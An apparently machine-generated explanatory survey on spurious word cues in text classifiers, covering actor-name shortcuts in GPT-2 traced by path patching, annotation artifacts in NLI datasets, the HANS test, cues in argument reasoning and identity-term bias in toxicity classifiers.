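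Some reliance on the less reliable feature can be statistically correct, because two imperfect features often predict better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data, and counted only the excess reliance as bias. The networks relied too much on a shortcut that was 85 per cent reliable and 64 times the size of the core feature. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models had relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

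This suggests two explanations for a large weight on "Spielberg". A logistic regression uses the name roughly as much as the training counts justify. A deep network may use it more than the counts justify, because the name is easier to use than the rest of the sentence. But these experiments used numbers and images, so extending the results to words is a guess.

Availability and predictivity are also hard to separate outside artificial data. In image experiments, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the label increased.

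#### Which of two features wins?

It is fairly predictable which of two competing features a recent language model will learn. The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes experiments in which two features of a text always occurred together in training. In one experiment, every text in one class was Spanish-language code, and every text in the other was English prose. After fine-tuning, the researchers tested the model on Spanish prose and English code and found that it had learned to classify texts by language.

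They repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, mostly with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They gave each feature a single "strength" score, much like a chess rating, and used the difference between two scores to predict which feature the fine-tuned model would follow. The predictions were right for 92.4 per cent of the pairs that weren't used to calculate the scores. Features that run through the whole text, such as its language, were among the strongest, while whether the text contained a lie was among the weakest.

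They also trained models on some counterexamples and found that the number of counterexamples mattered, rather than their proportion. If this holds for names, a few dozen bad reviews of Spielberg's films would help about as much in a large dataset as in a small one. An automated research system and a coding assistant did much of the experimental work. The writer thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80 per cent chance of being right.

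Pretraining can make the harder features easier to use. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on sentences whose labels fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. The models learned to represent grammatical features with relatively little pretraining data, but needed far more to favour the grammatical rule. So a model may be able to represent the criticism in a sentence and still classify it by the name it contains.

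### Do larger models rely on cues more?

A large network can fit every training example, including the two negative sentences about Spielberg, but this can make it rely more on the spurious cue. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied models with more parameters than they need to fit the training set perfectly, using two image datasets. In CelebA, the label was hair colour, which correlated with gender, and in Waterbirds it was bird type, which correlated with the background.

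In the main experiment, they modified plain ERM by multiplying each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so that a small group counted as much as a large one. They then measured worst-group error, which is the error on the group where the model did worst. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6 per cent. The largest networks fitted the training data perfectly, but their worst-group error was over 60 per cent. Their average error was lower than the smallest network's, so the problem would not have shown up in the usual measure.

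Their explanation is that training tends to find the solution that requires memorizing the fewest examples. In an invented example, 1,000 training sentences each name a director. The names alone give the right label for 950 of them, and the words of opinion alone give the right label for 800. Using the names therefore means memorizing 50 exceptions, while using the opinions means memorizing 200. A small model cannot memorize many examples, so it does badly on the reweighted loss if it ignores the minority group. A large model can use the names and memorize the 50 exceptions.

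Memorizing the 50 exceptions doesn't help the model with new sentences. It has learned something about each one, perhaps an unusual combination of words, that doesn't apply to the next bad review of a Spielberg film.

Sagawa and colleagues made this precise for a linear classifier with many random noise features. Each training example has its own pattern of noise, so the classifier can memorize an example by putting weight on its pattern, which corrects that prediction and hardly affects any other. Training finds the classifier that fits the training set with the smallest sum of squared weights, and each memorized example adds to that sum. The sum grows with the number of minority examples if the classifier uses the spurious feature, but with the size of the whole training set if it uses the core feature and that feature is noisy.

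In this linear model, once the classifier can fit all the training data, the solution is the same whether or not the groups are weighted differently. In simulations, the harm from a larger model disappeared when the majority and minority groups were equally large, or when the spurious feature was noisy enough compared with the core one.

This result does not show that bigger models always learn more spurious cues. With plain ERM, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group error at every size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested ERM more widely, with several image networks and BERT, and found that larger models did no worse on the worst group in any setting. On Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, larger pretrained models did better. Size made little difference for models trained from scratch.

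These findings are compatible because the training methods differ. The later result is more relevant to someone fine-tuning a pretrained text classifier in the ordinary way, and it gives no reason to choose a small model. But a bigger model doesn't necessarily close the gap between groups. *AGRO* (2022) reports that larger models and better pretraining raised both average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI without changing the difference between them.

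### Actor names in GPT-2

One clue to what happens inside a language model when it reads a name is that later layers seem to change more than early ones. Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews in which adjectives such as "good" and "awful" predicted the label to varying degrees. As more training reviews followed the pattern, the model became less accurate on validation reviews without it. Neuron activations in the last two layers also varied less from one review to the next, while the early layers barely changed.

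*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) traced the effect of individual names. Its dataset, ActorCorr, comes from a collection of long IMDB reviews, whereas the dataset that Wang and Culotta call IMDB contains Rotten Tomatoes sentences. A program finds the actors' names in each review and turns them into slots where the experimenters can insert any name. The experimenters shortened each review to two sentences, around an actor's name where possible, and matched the gender of the new name to the old one.

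For each model, a "good" actor's name was inserted only into positive training reviews, and a "bad" actor's name only into negative ones. The pairs were Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler, Meryl Streep and Kristen Stewart, Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage, and Cate Blanchett and Megan Fox. The choice was arbitrary and not based on their acting.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on 24,862 reviews, half of them positive. Each prompt contained a review and two options, A for negative and B for positive, and they compared only the model's scores for these two letters. The test set had about 10,000 reviews, each in three versions that differed only in whether they named the original actor, the good actor or the bad actor.

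When the names occurred in 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, the average accuracy of four models was as follows:

| Test reviews | Original actor | Good actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.09% | 96.78% | 54.30% |
| Negative | 69.91% | 33.43% | 87.41% |

The bad actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by almost 30 percentage points, and the good actor's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by over 36. The model correctly classified only a third of the negative reviews that mentioned the good actor, which is worse than guessing. The names raised accuracy when they agreed with the label.

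Eshuijs and colleagues summarize the damage as the Anti-Correlated Accuracy Change, or ACAC. For each class, they subtract the accuracy with the misleading name from the accuracy with the original name, then average the two differences:

ACAC = ½ [(84.09 − 54.30) + (69.91 − 33.43)] ≈ 33.1 percentage points

The paper gives the frequency of the names as 0.03 per cent in one place. This must be a typo, because it gives the number of reviews as 72, and 72 of 24,862 is 0.3 per cent.

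#### How many reviews does it take?

The effect depends heavily on how often the name occurs. It also differs greatly between actors, which the averages do not show. The next table gives accuracy on negative reviews, first with the original actor and then with the good one, for models trained with the names in 0.1, 0.3 and 1 per cent of reviews.

| Good actor | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
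| Morgan Freeman | 70 → 54 | 80 → 56 | 83 → 1 |
| Meryl Streep | 78 → 77 | 67 → 16 | 75 → 7 |
| Tom Hanks | 79 → 79 | 73 → 32 | 72 → 1 |
| Cate Blanchett | 87 → 72 | 60 → 31 | 77 → 4 |

At 1 per cent, or about 250 reviews, the name practically determines the label. At 0.1 per cent, or about 25 reviews, two of the names lower accuracy by around 15 points and the other two hardly lower it at all. Eshuijs and colleagues write that 0.1 per cent already has a significant impact, which is true on average but not for every name. Accuracy with the original actors also varies a lot between models, so some of the difference between actors may be due to the particular training run.

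The experiment also helps show whether the model learned the association during fine-tuning or picked up the person's reputation in pretraining, which the Spielberg example left open. GPT-2's pretraining data surely mentioned Meryl Streep and Tom Hanks. But at a frequency of 0.01 per cent, or two or three reviews, the good actor's name changed accuracy on negative reviews by about 2 points or less for three of the four actors. The large effects appear only when the inserted names are more frequent, so reputation alone can't explain them. The exception is Blanchett, whose name lowered accuracy by 5.5 points even at the lowest frequency.

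In real reviews a name rarely occurs with only one label, so Eshuijs and colleagues varied the *purity* of the cue, the share of its occurrences that have the expected label. With the name in 0.1 per cent of reviews and a purity of 80 per cent, misleading names still lowered accuracy by 4 points. That is roughly 20 reviews with one label and 5 with the other, close to the invented counts for "Spielberg". The effect of an individual name is small, but a collection of film reviews contains many names.

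### From the name to the label

To find out which parts of GPT-2 produce the effect, Eshuijs and colleagues used a method called path patching. It relies on how a transformer, the type of network behind both GPT-2 and BERT, processes a text. The network splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. Every layer then adds something to these vectors in two ways:

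- *Attention heads* copy information from one token's vector to another's. An attention score determines how much a head takes from each token.
- A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) works on each token's vector separately. Earlier research suggests that it can add stored knowledge, such as facts about a person whose name has just occurred.

The vector of the last token in the prompt determines the answer. This vector is the sum of what all the layers have added, so one can calculate how much each addition favours A over B. The difference between the two letters' scores is called the *logit difference*.

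Path patching compares a review that contains the bad actor's name with a copy that contains a random name of the same gender and the same number of tokens. It takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the review with the bad actor's name and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on the copy with the random name and save the output of every head and MLP.
3. Run it on the bad actor's review again, but replace the output of one component with the saved output from the copy. Record how much the logit difference changes.

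If the change is large, that component carries information about the name that matters for the label. The experimenters can also let the replaced output affect only the final answer, or only certain later components, and so trace the path backwards through the network from the answer.

They did this for 200 positive reviews containing the bad actor's name. The component with the largest direct effect on the answer was head 11.2, head 2 in GPT-2's last layer (layers are numbered from 0 to 11). Heads 10.10 and 10.6, one layer earlier, had smaller effects. Eshuijs and colleagues call these Label Heads because their output directly favours one of the labels. Head 11.2 had higher attention scores for the bad actor's name than for random names, and its output moved the logit difference further.

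No MLP had much direct effect on the answer. But when the researchers patched the inputs to the Label Heads, the MLPs mattered most, especially the one in the first layer. They interpret this to mean that the MLPs add information about the actor to the vectors of the name's tokens. The Label Heads then read this information and write a preference for "negative" into the vector of the last token.

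Eshuijs and colleagues describe this reliance on a name as a premature decision. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the vector for a name can depend only on the name and the words before it. If a review mentions Morgan Freeman at the start and says at the end that the reviewer fell asleep, the vector for his name cannot reflect the ending. However, the attention head that reads this vector operates at the end of the prompt, where the whole review is available. The model therefore associates the name with a label early but makes its decision at the end.

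#### How much does this path explain?

They checked the path by trying to recreate the effect without the bad actor's name. They ran the model on reviews with a random name and inserted the saved activity from that actor's reviews along this path, from the first MLP to the Label Heads and from there to the answer. Everything else stayed as it was.

| Test reviews | Random name | Bad actor | Random name with the path inserted |
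|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 83.1% | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Negative | 72.2% | 88.8% | 83.6% |

On positive reviews, the path alone lowered accuracy by 11 points, which is 57 per cent of the effect of the name itself. On negative reviews, it restored 69 per cent of the effect. This is good evidence that the path contributes to the error, because the input no longer included the bad actor's name. But the remaining 31 to 43 per cent of the effect must come through other parts of the model, perhaps the later MLPs, which also had some influence.

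The pattern was similar in other models, with early MLPs and late attention heads contributing most to the effect, but the specific heads varied more. Head 11.2 was again the most important for the other three bad actors, but it was not among the top three heads in further runs with Adam Sandler's name, including one at the same frequency. Head 11.2 is therefore not a fixed "actor head" in GPT-2, and anyone who wants to switch off the responsible heads has to find them again in each trained model.

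The path was also clearest when the name was common in the training data. With fewer examples, more components were involved and each contributed less. At the lowest frequencies, the most important head responded to the actor's name about the same as to a random name. This kind of analysis therefore works best on strong cues, but most cues in real data may be weaker because the names are rare.

It is also uncertain how far the result applies to BERT, which Wang and colleagues used in their experiments. BERT reads in both directions, so its vector for "Spielberg" can already reflect "he just didn't do it for me" later in the sentence. Eshuijs and colleagues studied only models that read from left to right, partly because the flow of information is easier to follow in them.

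## Which word cues did earlier studies find?

In the GPT-2 experiment, the researchers added the actors' names to the training reviews, but real film reviews also contain names that occur mostly with one label. A classifier trained on such reviews relied on these names as early as 2017. Over the next two years, researchers found similar cues in other tasks, often common words such as "not". Some of these studies show only that a dataset contains a cue, while others show that a model used it.

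### Names and ratings in film reviews

In his doctoral thesis on measuring emotion in text, *Towards a Science of Human Stories*, Reagan (2017) trained a naive Bayes classifier on a tenth of a collection of labelled film reviews and tested it on the rest. The classifier used the 5,000 most frequent words, except the top 30. Over 100 trials, it labelled 75.7 per cent of the reviews correctly, which was better than the sentiment dictionaries he compared it with. These dictionaries are lists of words that people have scored for happiness in advance.

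Reagan looked at the words that most favoured one label. Many were specific to the training reviews, including actors' names. Naive Bayes computes a word's weight directly from its counts, so these words are evidence about the model as well as the data. But Reagan doesn't report the accuracy without the names, so it is unclear how many classifications depended on them.

He also used the classifier five times to rank the sections of the *New York Times* by happiness. The "Television" section was by far the happiest in one ranking and by far the least happy in another. Nobody had labelled the sections, so this test has no accuracy figure, but the two rankings can't both be right. They may differ because articles about television mention many actors, whose scores depend on which films happened to be in the training sample.

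Five years later, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (*Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, 2022) found groups of names like these automatically. Their program first learned a grammar (rules for building sentences out of parts) from IMDb reviews, without using the labels. Each symbol in the grammar came to stand for a kind of phrase. One mostly produced names, for example, and another produced ratings. The program then measured how informative each phrase was about the label, and grouped the most informative phrases by symbol and by the label they appeared with more often.

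| Pattern | Examples | Training reviews | Share with the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative names | "steven seagal", "uwe boll", "van damme" | 174 | 95.5% negative |
| Positive names | "walter matthau", "jon voight", "james stewart" | 751 | 88.6% positive |
| Negative ratings | "4/10", "3/10", "1/10" | 429 | 96.8% negative |
| Positive ratings | "10/10", "8/10", "7/10" | 486 | 98.8% positive |
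| Negative durations | "30 minutes", "90 minutes", "2 hours" | 1,412 | 76.7% negative |

Friedman and colleagues call the names "actors", although Uwe Boll is a director and another entry, Philo Vance, is a fictional detective. The percentages also partly reflect how the names were grouped. A name entered the negative group because it occurred mostly in negative reviews, so new reviews would probably show a weaker pattern. They tested trained models only on other datasets, so they show that the film review data contain these cues, but not whether a model uses them.

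IMDb's labels come from the stars that reviewers give, so a written rating such as "10/10" repeats the label in the text. Few people would call it spurious in the way that "Spielberg" is, since changing "10/10" to "1/10" changes what the reviewer says about the film. But a classifier that relies on written ratings has learned to find the label rather than interpret the rest of the review, and it will do worse wherever reviewers don't write their ratings out. Durations such as "90 minutes" are more like names, because they aren't criticisms in themselves, even though reviewers often mention a film's length to complain about wasted time.

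Friedman and colleagues don't include "Spielberg" among the names they print. Steven Seagal is a better-documented example. His name correlates with negative labels in their IMDb data, in the Rotten Tomatoes sentences that Wang and Culotta used, and in the reviews from the NLTK exercise. Chance or one team's way of collecting reviews is unlikely to explain the same result in three collections. The simplest explanation is that reviewers dislike his films, just as Wang and Culotta attributed the positive correlation for "Spielberg" to reviewers liking Spielberg's films. However, the published evidence for "Spielberg" comes from a single collection.

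Researchers can also create a cue by choosing where their texts come from. SUBJ, a dataset for telling subjective sentences from objective ones, takes its subjective sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews and its objective ones from IMDb plot summaries. Friedman and colleagues found that phrases such as "the film" and "this movie" occurred in 980 training sentences, 86.3 per cent of them subjective. Phrases such as "his wife" and "his father" occurred in 1,628, of which 80.1 per cent were objective. Plot summaries are about characters and their families, but "his wife" doesn't make a sentence objective. If the researchers had taken objective sentences from film encyclopedias, "this movie" might well have been a cue for objective sentences instead.

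### Negation and the habits of crowd workers

SNLI and MultiNLI are datasets for a task called natural language inference. Each example has two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*. Given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), can't be true (contradiction), or might be true (neutral). To build SNLI, researchers showed image captions to crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. The workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. MultiNLI used the same procedure with premises from several genres, including fiction and telephone conversations.

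The label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis shouldn't do much better than always choosing the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* with fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0 per cent of SNLI correctly, against 34.3 per cent for the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9 and 52.3 per cent, against about 35.

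The words most typical of each label may explain how this was possible. Contradictions often contained "nobody", "no" or "never". Entailed hypotheses used general words such as "animal" and "instrument", and neutral ones included extra details such as "tall", "sad" or a reason beginning with "because". Gururangan and colleagues infer that workers used quick strategies to write hypotheses for each label. In one SNLI example, the caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks. The worker contradicted it by writing that she is "not taking money", and wrote a neutral sentence by adding that she sells them "to help provide for her family".

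Nearly all the people in the photographs are doing something, so a sentence that says they are sleeping contradicts most captions. The word "cat" is also a sign of contradiction, probably because the captions often describe dogs.

The instructions may have encouraged these habits. SNLI's guidelines gave the workers an example about two dogs running through a field. The entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animals" and "outdoors" are cues for entailment in the finished dataset. In the neutral sentence, some puppies were running "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses like this one became a cue for neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues didn't test other instructions, so this part of the explanation is a good guess.

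No single word accounts for the classifier's 67 per cent accuracy. The five words most typical of contradictions in SNLI each occur in at most 3.2 per cent of contradictions, so the classifier had to combine many weak cues. The length of the hypothesis was another cue. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

#### Do the cues come from the writing?

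Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, with a neural network that saw only the hypothesis. On six of them, the network did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest gain was on SNLI, where its accuracy was 69.0 per cent, against 34.3 per cent for guessing. In their counts, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88 per cent of them in a contradiction.

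Like SNLI, MPE, another of the ten, uses captions of Flickr photographs. Its makers simplified existing captions to create the hypotheses and then asked people to label the pairs, so nobody wrote a hypothesis to fit a label. The hypothesis-only network did no better on MPE than always choosing the most common label, and few of the top words pointed strongly to any label. This suggests that SNLI's cues come from the way people wrote the hypotheses rather than from the photographs. But MPE has only about 10,000 pairs, compared with about 550,000 in SNLI, so the network had much less data to learn from.

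A second comparison supports the same conclusion. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, a 2018 paper, presents inference pairs made from questions about films and their correct and incorrect answers. The words most typical of the non-entailments didn't include negations, and an example's length had little or no correlation with its label.

Poliak and colleagues don't attribute every cue to crowd workers, because two datasets without sentences written by such workers also had cues. In one, a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and some of the results were ungrammatical, such as "That is the way the system creations". Bad grammar had become a sign of the "not entailed" label. Of 50 entailed hypotheses that the network classified correctly, 88 per cent were grammatical, compared with 20 per cent of 50 correctly classified hypotheses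 that were not entailed.

The other dataset's questions were about the properties of people and things in a sentence. Without the premise, the network could correctly classify "Experts were sentient" as true and "The campaign was sentient" as false. It did so using the world knowledge that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Such items may not belong in a test of inference, but it seems wrong to call this knowledge a mistake.

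"Spielberg" lies between these cases. Like "experts", the name carries information about the world, but experts are always sentient, while a Spielberg film may be bad. Different instructions to the SNLI writers might have removed most of the correlation for "nobody", but new instructions wouldn't help with "Spielberg" because critics didn't write their reviews to produce examples of a label.

#### Do models with both sentences use the cues?

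A hypothesis-only classifier's score shows that the data contain cues, but a model that is also given the premise might not use them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore trained three leading models of the time on full pairs. They split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" pairs, which it had misclassified. The best model scored 93.4 per cent on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones. On one of the MultiNLI test sets, it scored 87.6 per cent on easy pairs and 64.1 per cent on hard ones.

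Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on the cues. That would explain the gap, but the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons. The models must also have learned something from the premises, because 72.7 per cent is far above the one-in-three accuracy expected from guessing.

*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) seems to contradict this. The researchers trained BERT and two similar models on full MultiNLI pairs and removed the premise only at test time. BERT's accuracy was 35.5 per cent, almost exactly what it would get by always choosing the most common label. An older type of network reached 45.2 per cent. The researchers took this as a sign that BERT and similar models don't exploit the cues.

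That conclusion seems too strong, because BERT had never seen pairs without a premise and may have given nearly all of them the same label. That would show that it needs a premise, but it could still rely on "never" when it has one. Errors on complete pairs are better evidence. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) divides MultiNLI by label and by whether a pair contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Ordinary models tended to do worst on neutral pairs with one of these words. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, because entailments with one of these words were even rarer in training (1,521 of 206,175 examples).

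Friedman and colleagues compared BERT's accuracy on examples that follow a pattern with its accuracy on those that break it. SNLI had 1,235 training pairs in which the hypothesis replaced the subject with an opposite, such as "man" with "woman", and 91.1 per cent of them were contradictions. In new pairs with this pattern, BERT was right 96.9 per cent of the time when the label was contradiction and 61.5 per cent when it was something else. They found a similar gap when BERT had to decide whether two questions from the website Quora were paraphrases. Pairs in which both questions mentioned a popular topic, such as Donald Trump or the new year, were usually paraphrases. Among such pairs, BERT classified 98.4 per cent of the paraphrases correctly and 56.9 per cent of the others.

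A shared topic is an unreliable cue, like a director's name, because two questions about Donald Trump can ask quite different things. The cue probably entered the data because many Quora users ask the same questions about the same popular subjects.

They also edited SNLI pairs to separate the cue from the rest of the sentence. They took contradictions that BERT had classified correctly and added an adjective to the subject of the hypothesis, changing "a man is taking photos of a wedding" to "a sad man is taking photos of a wedding", for example. This doesn't resolve the contradiction, but added adjectives are typical of neutral hypotheses. In 45.6 per cent of cases, at least one edit changed BERT's answer to "neutral". The rate for a single edit would be lower, because some cases had several edited versions. Even so, this is much better evidence that the model uses the cue than a hypothesis-only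 score is.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

Word overlap gives one of the clearest results on shortcuts, although it isn't an n-gram because it depends on both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MultiNLI assume an entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. This rule works for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but doesn't entail the hypothesis.

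MultiNLI's training set had 2,158 pairs that supported the overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it. Of those 261, 133 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could treat these as exceptions and still apply the rule to everything else. The supporting pairs may come from the habits of crowd workers. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8 per cent of entailed hypotheses in SNLI contained only words from the premise, against 0.2 per cent of the others, and suggested that workers often wrote them by deleting words from the premise.

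McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to distinguish use of the rule from real inference. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The rule gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the other half. They also tested two narrower versions of the rule. The *subsequence* rule accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The *constituent* rule accepts any complete grammatical part of the premise, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

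They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, where it reached 84 per cent accuracy. For HANS, they combined "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, non-entailment, so guessing would give 50 per cent. BERT's accuracy was:

| Correct label | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| Non-entailment | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" to almost everything, and three older models did even worse than BERT on word overlap. BERT got every non-entailment wrong when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, as in "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

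BERT's lopsided errors are hard to explain by the test's difficulty alone, even though the sentences are somewhat unusual. McCoy and colleagues tested 95 crowd workers, who got 76 per cent right. Their accuracy was almost the same for entailments (75 per cent) as for non-entailments (77 per cent), so their mistakes didn't follow the rule. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent.

It is less clear whether the model or its training data is at fault. Other research had found that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, so it could probably identify who did what to whom. McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, about 8 per cent of MultiNLI's size. BERT's accuracy rose to almost 100 per cent on every part of HANS. This supports their view that MultiNLI did too little to train BERT to use the grammatical information it already had.

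BERT could also learn a new shortcut from the new pairs. When the researchers left out one type of pair in which a passive premise entails the hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", BERT got all pairs of that type wrong. Many of the remaining training pairs had a passive premise that didn't entail the hypothesis, and BERT had probably learned that a passive premise meant non-entailment.

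### "Not" in arguments

BERT came within three points of untrained people on a test of reasoning about arguments. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found that most, and perhaps all, of this success came from word cues.

Each item in the test has a claim, a reason for it, and two possible assumptions, or *warrants*, only one of which makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google isn't a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, collected warrants from crowd workers for about 2,000 real arguments in news comments.

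BERT's best run scored 77 per cent, against about 80 for untrained people. Niven and Kao found this suspicious, because the items require facts about the world that nobody had given the model. They looked for words that occurred in only one of the two warrants and measured two things:

- The *coverage* of a word is the share of items in which it occurs in one warrant but not the other.
- Its *productivity* is the share of those items in which the warrant with the word is correct.

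For "not", coverage was 64 per cent and productivity 61 per cent. A model that picked the warrant with "not" whenever it could, and guessed otherwise, would score

0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 ≈ 0.57

or 57 per cent. On the test set alone, where the productivity of "not" was only 52 per cent, the same strategy would score about 52. "Not" was the strongest single cue they found, but it can't explain a score of 77 on its own. Other words, such as "is" and "do", and pairs of words, such as "will not", also had some predictive value.

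To measure the cues together, Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone. Its best score was 71 per cent, which rose to 75 when they added only the reasons and 73 when they added only the claims. They add these gains of four and two points to 71 and conclude that cues explain the whole 77 per cent. This sum is somewhat unreliable because it combines the best of 20 runs from different set-ups. The median score with warrants and reasons was lower than with warrants alone.

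Their second experiment is more convincing. For each item, they made a copy with the opposite claim, so that the other warrant became correct. In the Google example, the new claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and the warrant that all other search engines redirect to Google now supports it. Every word in the warrants is then equally common in correct and incorrect answers. A model that ignores the claim will choose the same warrant both times and get exactly one right.

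BERT trained on the original data averaged 50 per cent on this new test, and its best run reached 53, so the model's success didn't depend on following the argument. An earlier paper on the same task, *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018), had already reported that its model scored almost as well without the claims (60.6 per cent) as with them (64.4 per cent).

Niven and Kao don't explain why "not" appears more often in the correct warrants. The two warrants in an item had to be similar but lead to opposite conclusions, and the easiest way to write such a pair is to add or remove a negation. That explains why "not" so often occurs in only one of them, but not why that one is more often correct, which is perhaps due to the kinds of claims the writers started from. Unlike "Spielberg" in a review, "not" affects the meaning of each warrant. It is still a poor guide to the right answer, because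 that depends on how the warrant fits the claim.

### Identity terms in toxic comments

Wang and Culotta give the example of toxicity classifiers that flag harmless remarks about a group. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020) describe this problem in Perspective API for words such as "gay" and "woman". Perspective API is a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that the *New York Times* and other sites used to filter comments. The researchers attribute the problem to the training data, in which people often mention these groups with contempt.

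Like the correlation for "Spielberg", which reflects what critics thought of his films, this one reflects what the people who wrote the comments thought of a group. They had no label in mind, and the word itself doesn't make a comment abusive. But here the errors affect the people the abuse was aimed at, because members of a group often name the group when they write about themselves.

*SS-BERT* (2021) gives examples of comments that a BERT classifier labelled as toxic. In one, the writer said he was a gay man and invited others to chat. Another said that men and women are segregated in mosques. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022), a model gave the sentence "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" an 85 per cent probability of being toxic.

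Such examples leave the same doubt as the original Spielberg sentence, since "disrespectful" may have contributed to the score. Many researchers therefore measure the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless comments that a classifier labels as toxic. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) does this for comments that mention an identity term, using just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. A higher rate for these comments shows that the problem is common, though swapping the term would test its effect more directly.

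The effect also depends on the words around the term. The 2022 paper examined 487 Wikipedia test comments that mention "gay" and grouped them by the words that mattered most to the model. Some groups consisted of harmless comments that also contained words such as "homosexual" or "LGBT". Comments that discuss sexuality in neutral terms are mostly harmless, so the data don't support a rule that "gay" means toxic.

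The same analysis found an unexpected cue, the phrase "redirect talk:". More than 1 per cent of the test comments began with it, and all of these were harmless because software had generated them. Almost 1 per cent of the training comments were of the same kind. A model can easily learn this phrase and score better on the test set, although the phrase has nothing to do with how people insult one another.

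Later classifiers still made such errors. *SLAyiNG* (2025) collects examples of queer slang, all harmless according to its makers. HateBERT, a version of BERT for detecting abuse, classified 31.16 per cent of them as toxic. A simpler classifier, used to filter the Dolma text collection, classified 7.81 per cent as toxic. Examples with slurs that the community has reclaimed got the highest scores, but some expressions without slurs, such as "throw shade", scored as high. The figures don't include similar sentences without slang, so they don't show how much of the error comes from the slang.

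People who label comments for toxicity can add to the correlation. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared ratings from LGBTQ people with those from a control group. One comment criticised the phrase "he did this because he is gay" as bigotry, and 80 per cent of the control raters called the comment toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. Another comment called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour, and all the LGBTQ raters but none of the control raters called it toxic. These are selected examples, but they show that a label can depend on who reads the comment. If raters react to the word "gay" itself, the cue is in the labels before any model is trained on them. In the Rotten Tomatoes data, the label is the critic's own verdict, so no outside rater could have marked a sentence as positive because it mentioned Spielberg.

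## How can spurious words be found, and how can one tell that a model uses them?

Swapping a name, as in the Spielberg diagram, only helps someone who already suspects that name. A classifier's vocabulary contains thousands of words, and most shortcuts are less obvious than a famous director's name, so researchers have written programs to search for them. A program that finds spurious words may reveal little about which words a model uses, and vice versa, because spuriousness depends on the task and use depends on the model. For example, a good sentiment model uses "wonderful", which isn't spurious, and may ignore a spurious word that happens to correlate with praise.

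### Matching similar sentences

Wang and Culotta begin with words that their logistic regression model certainly uses, keeping those with a large positive or negative weight. This leaves 366 candidates for the film reviews. They then try to find out which are spurious.

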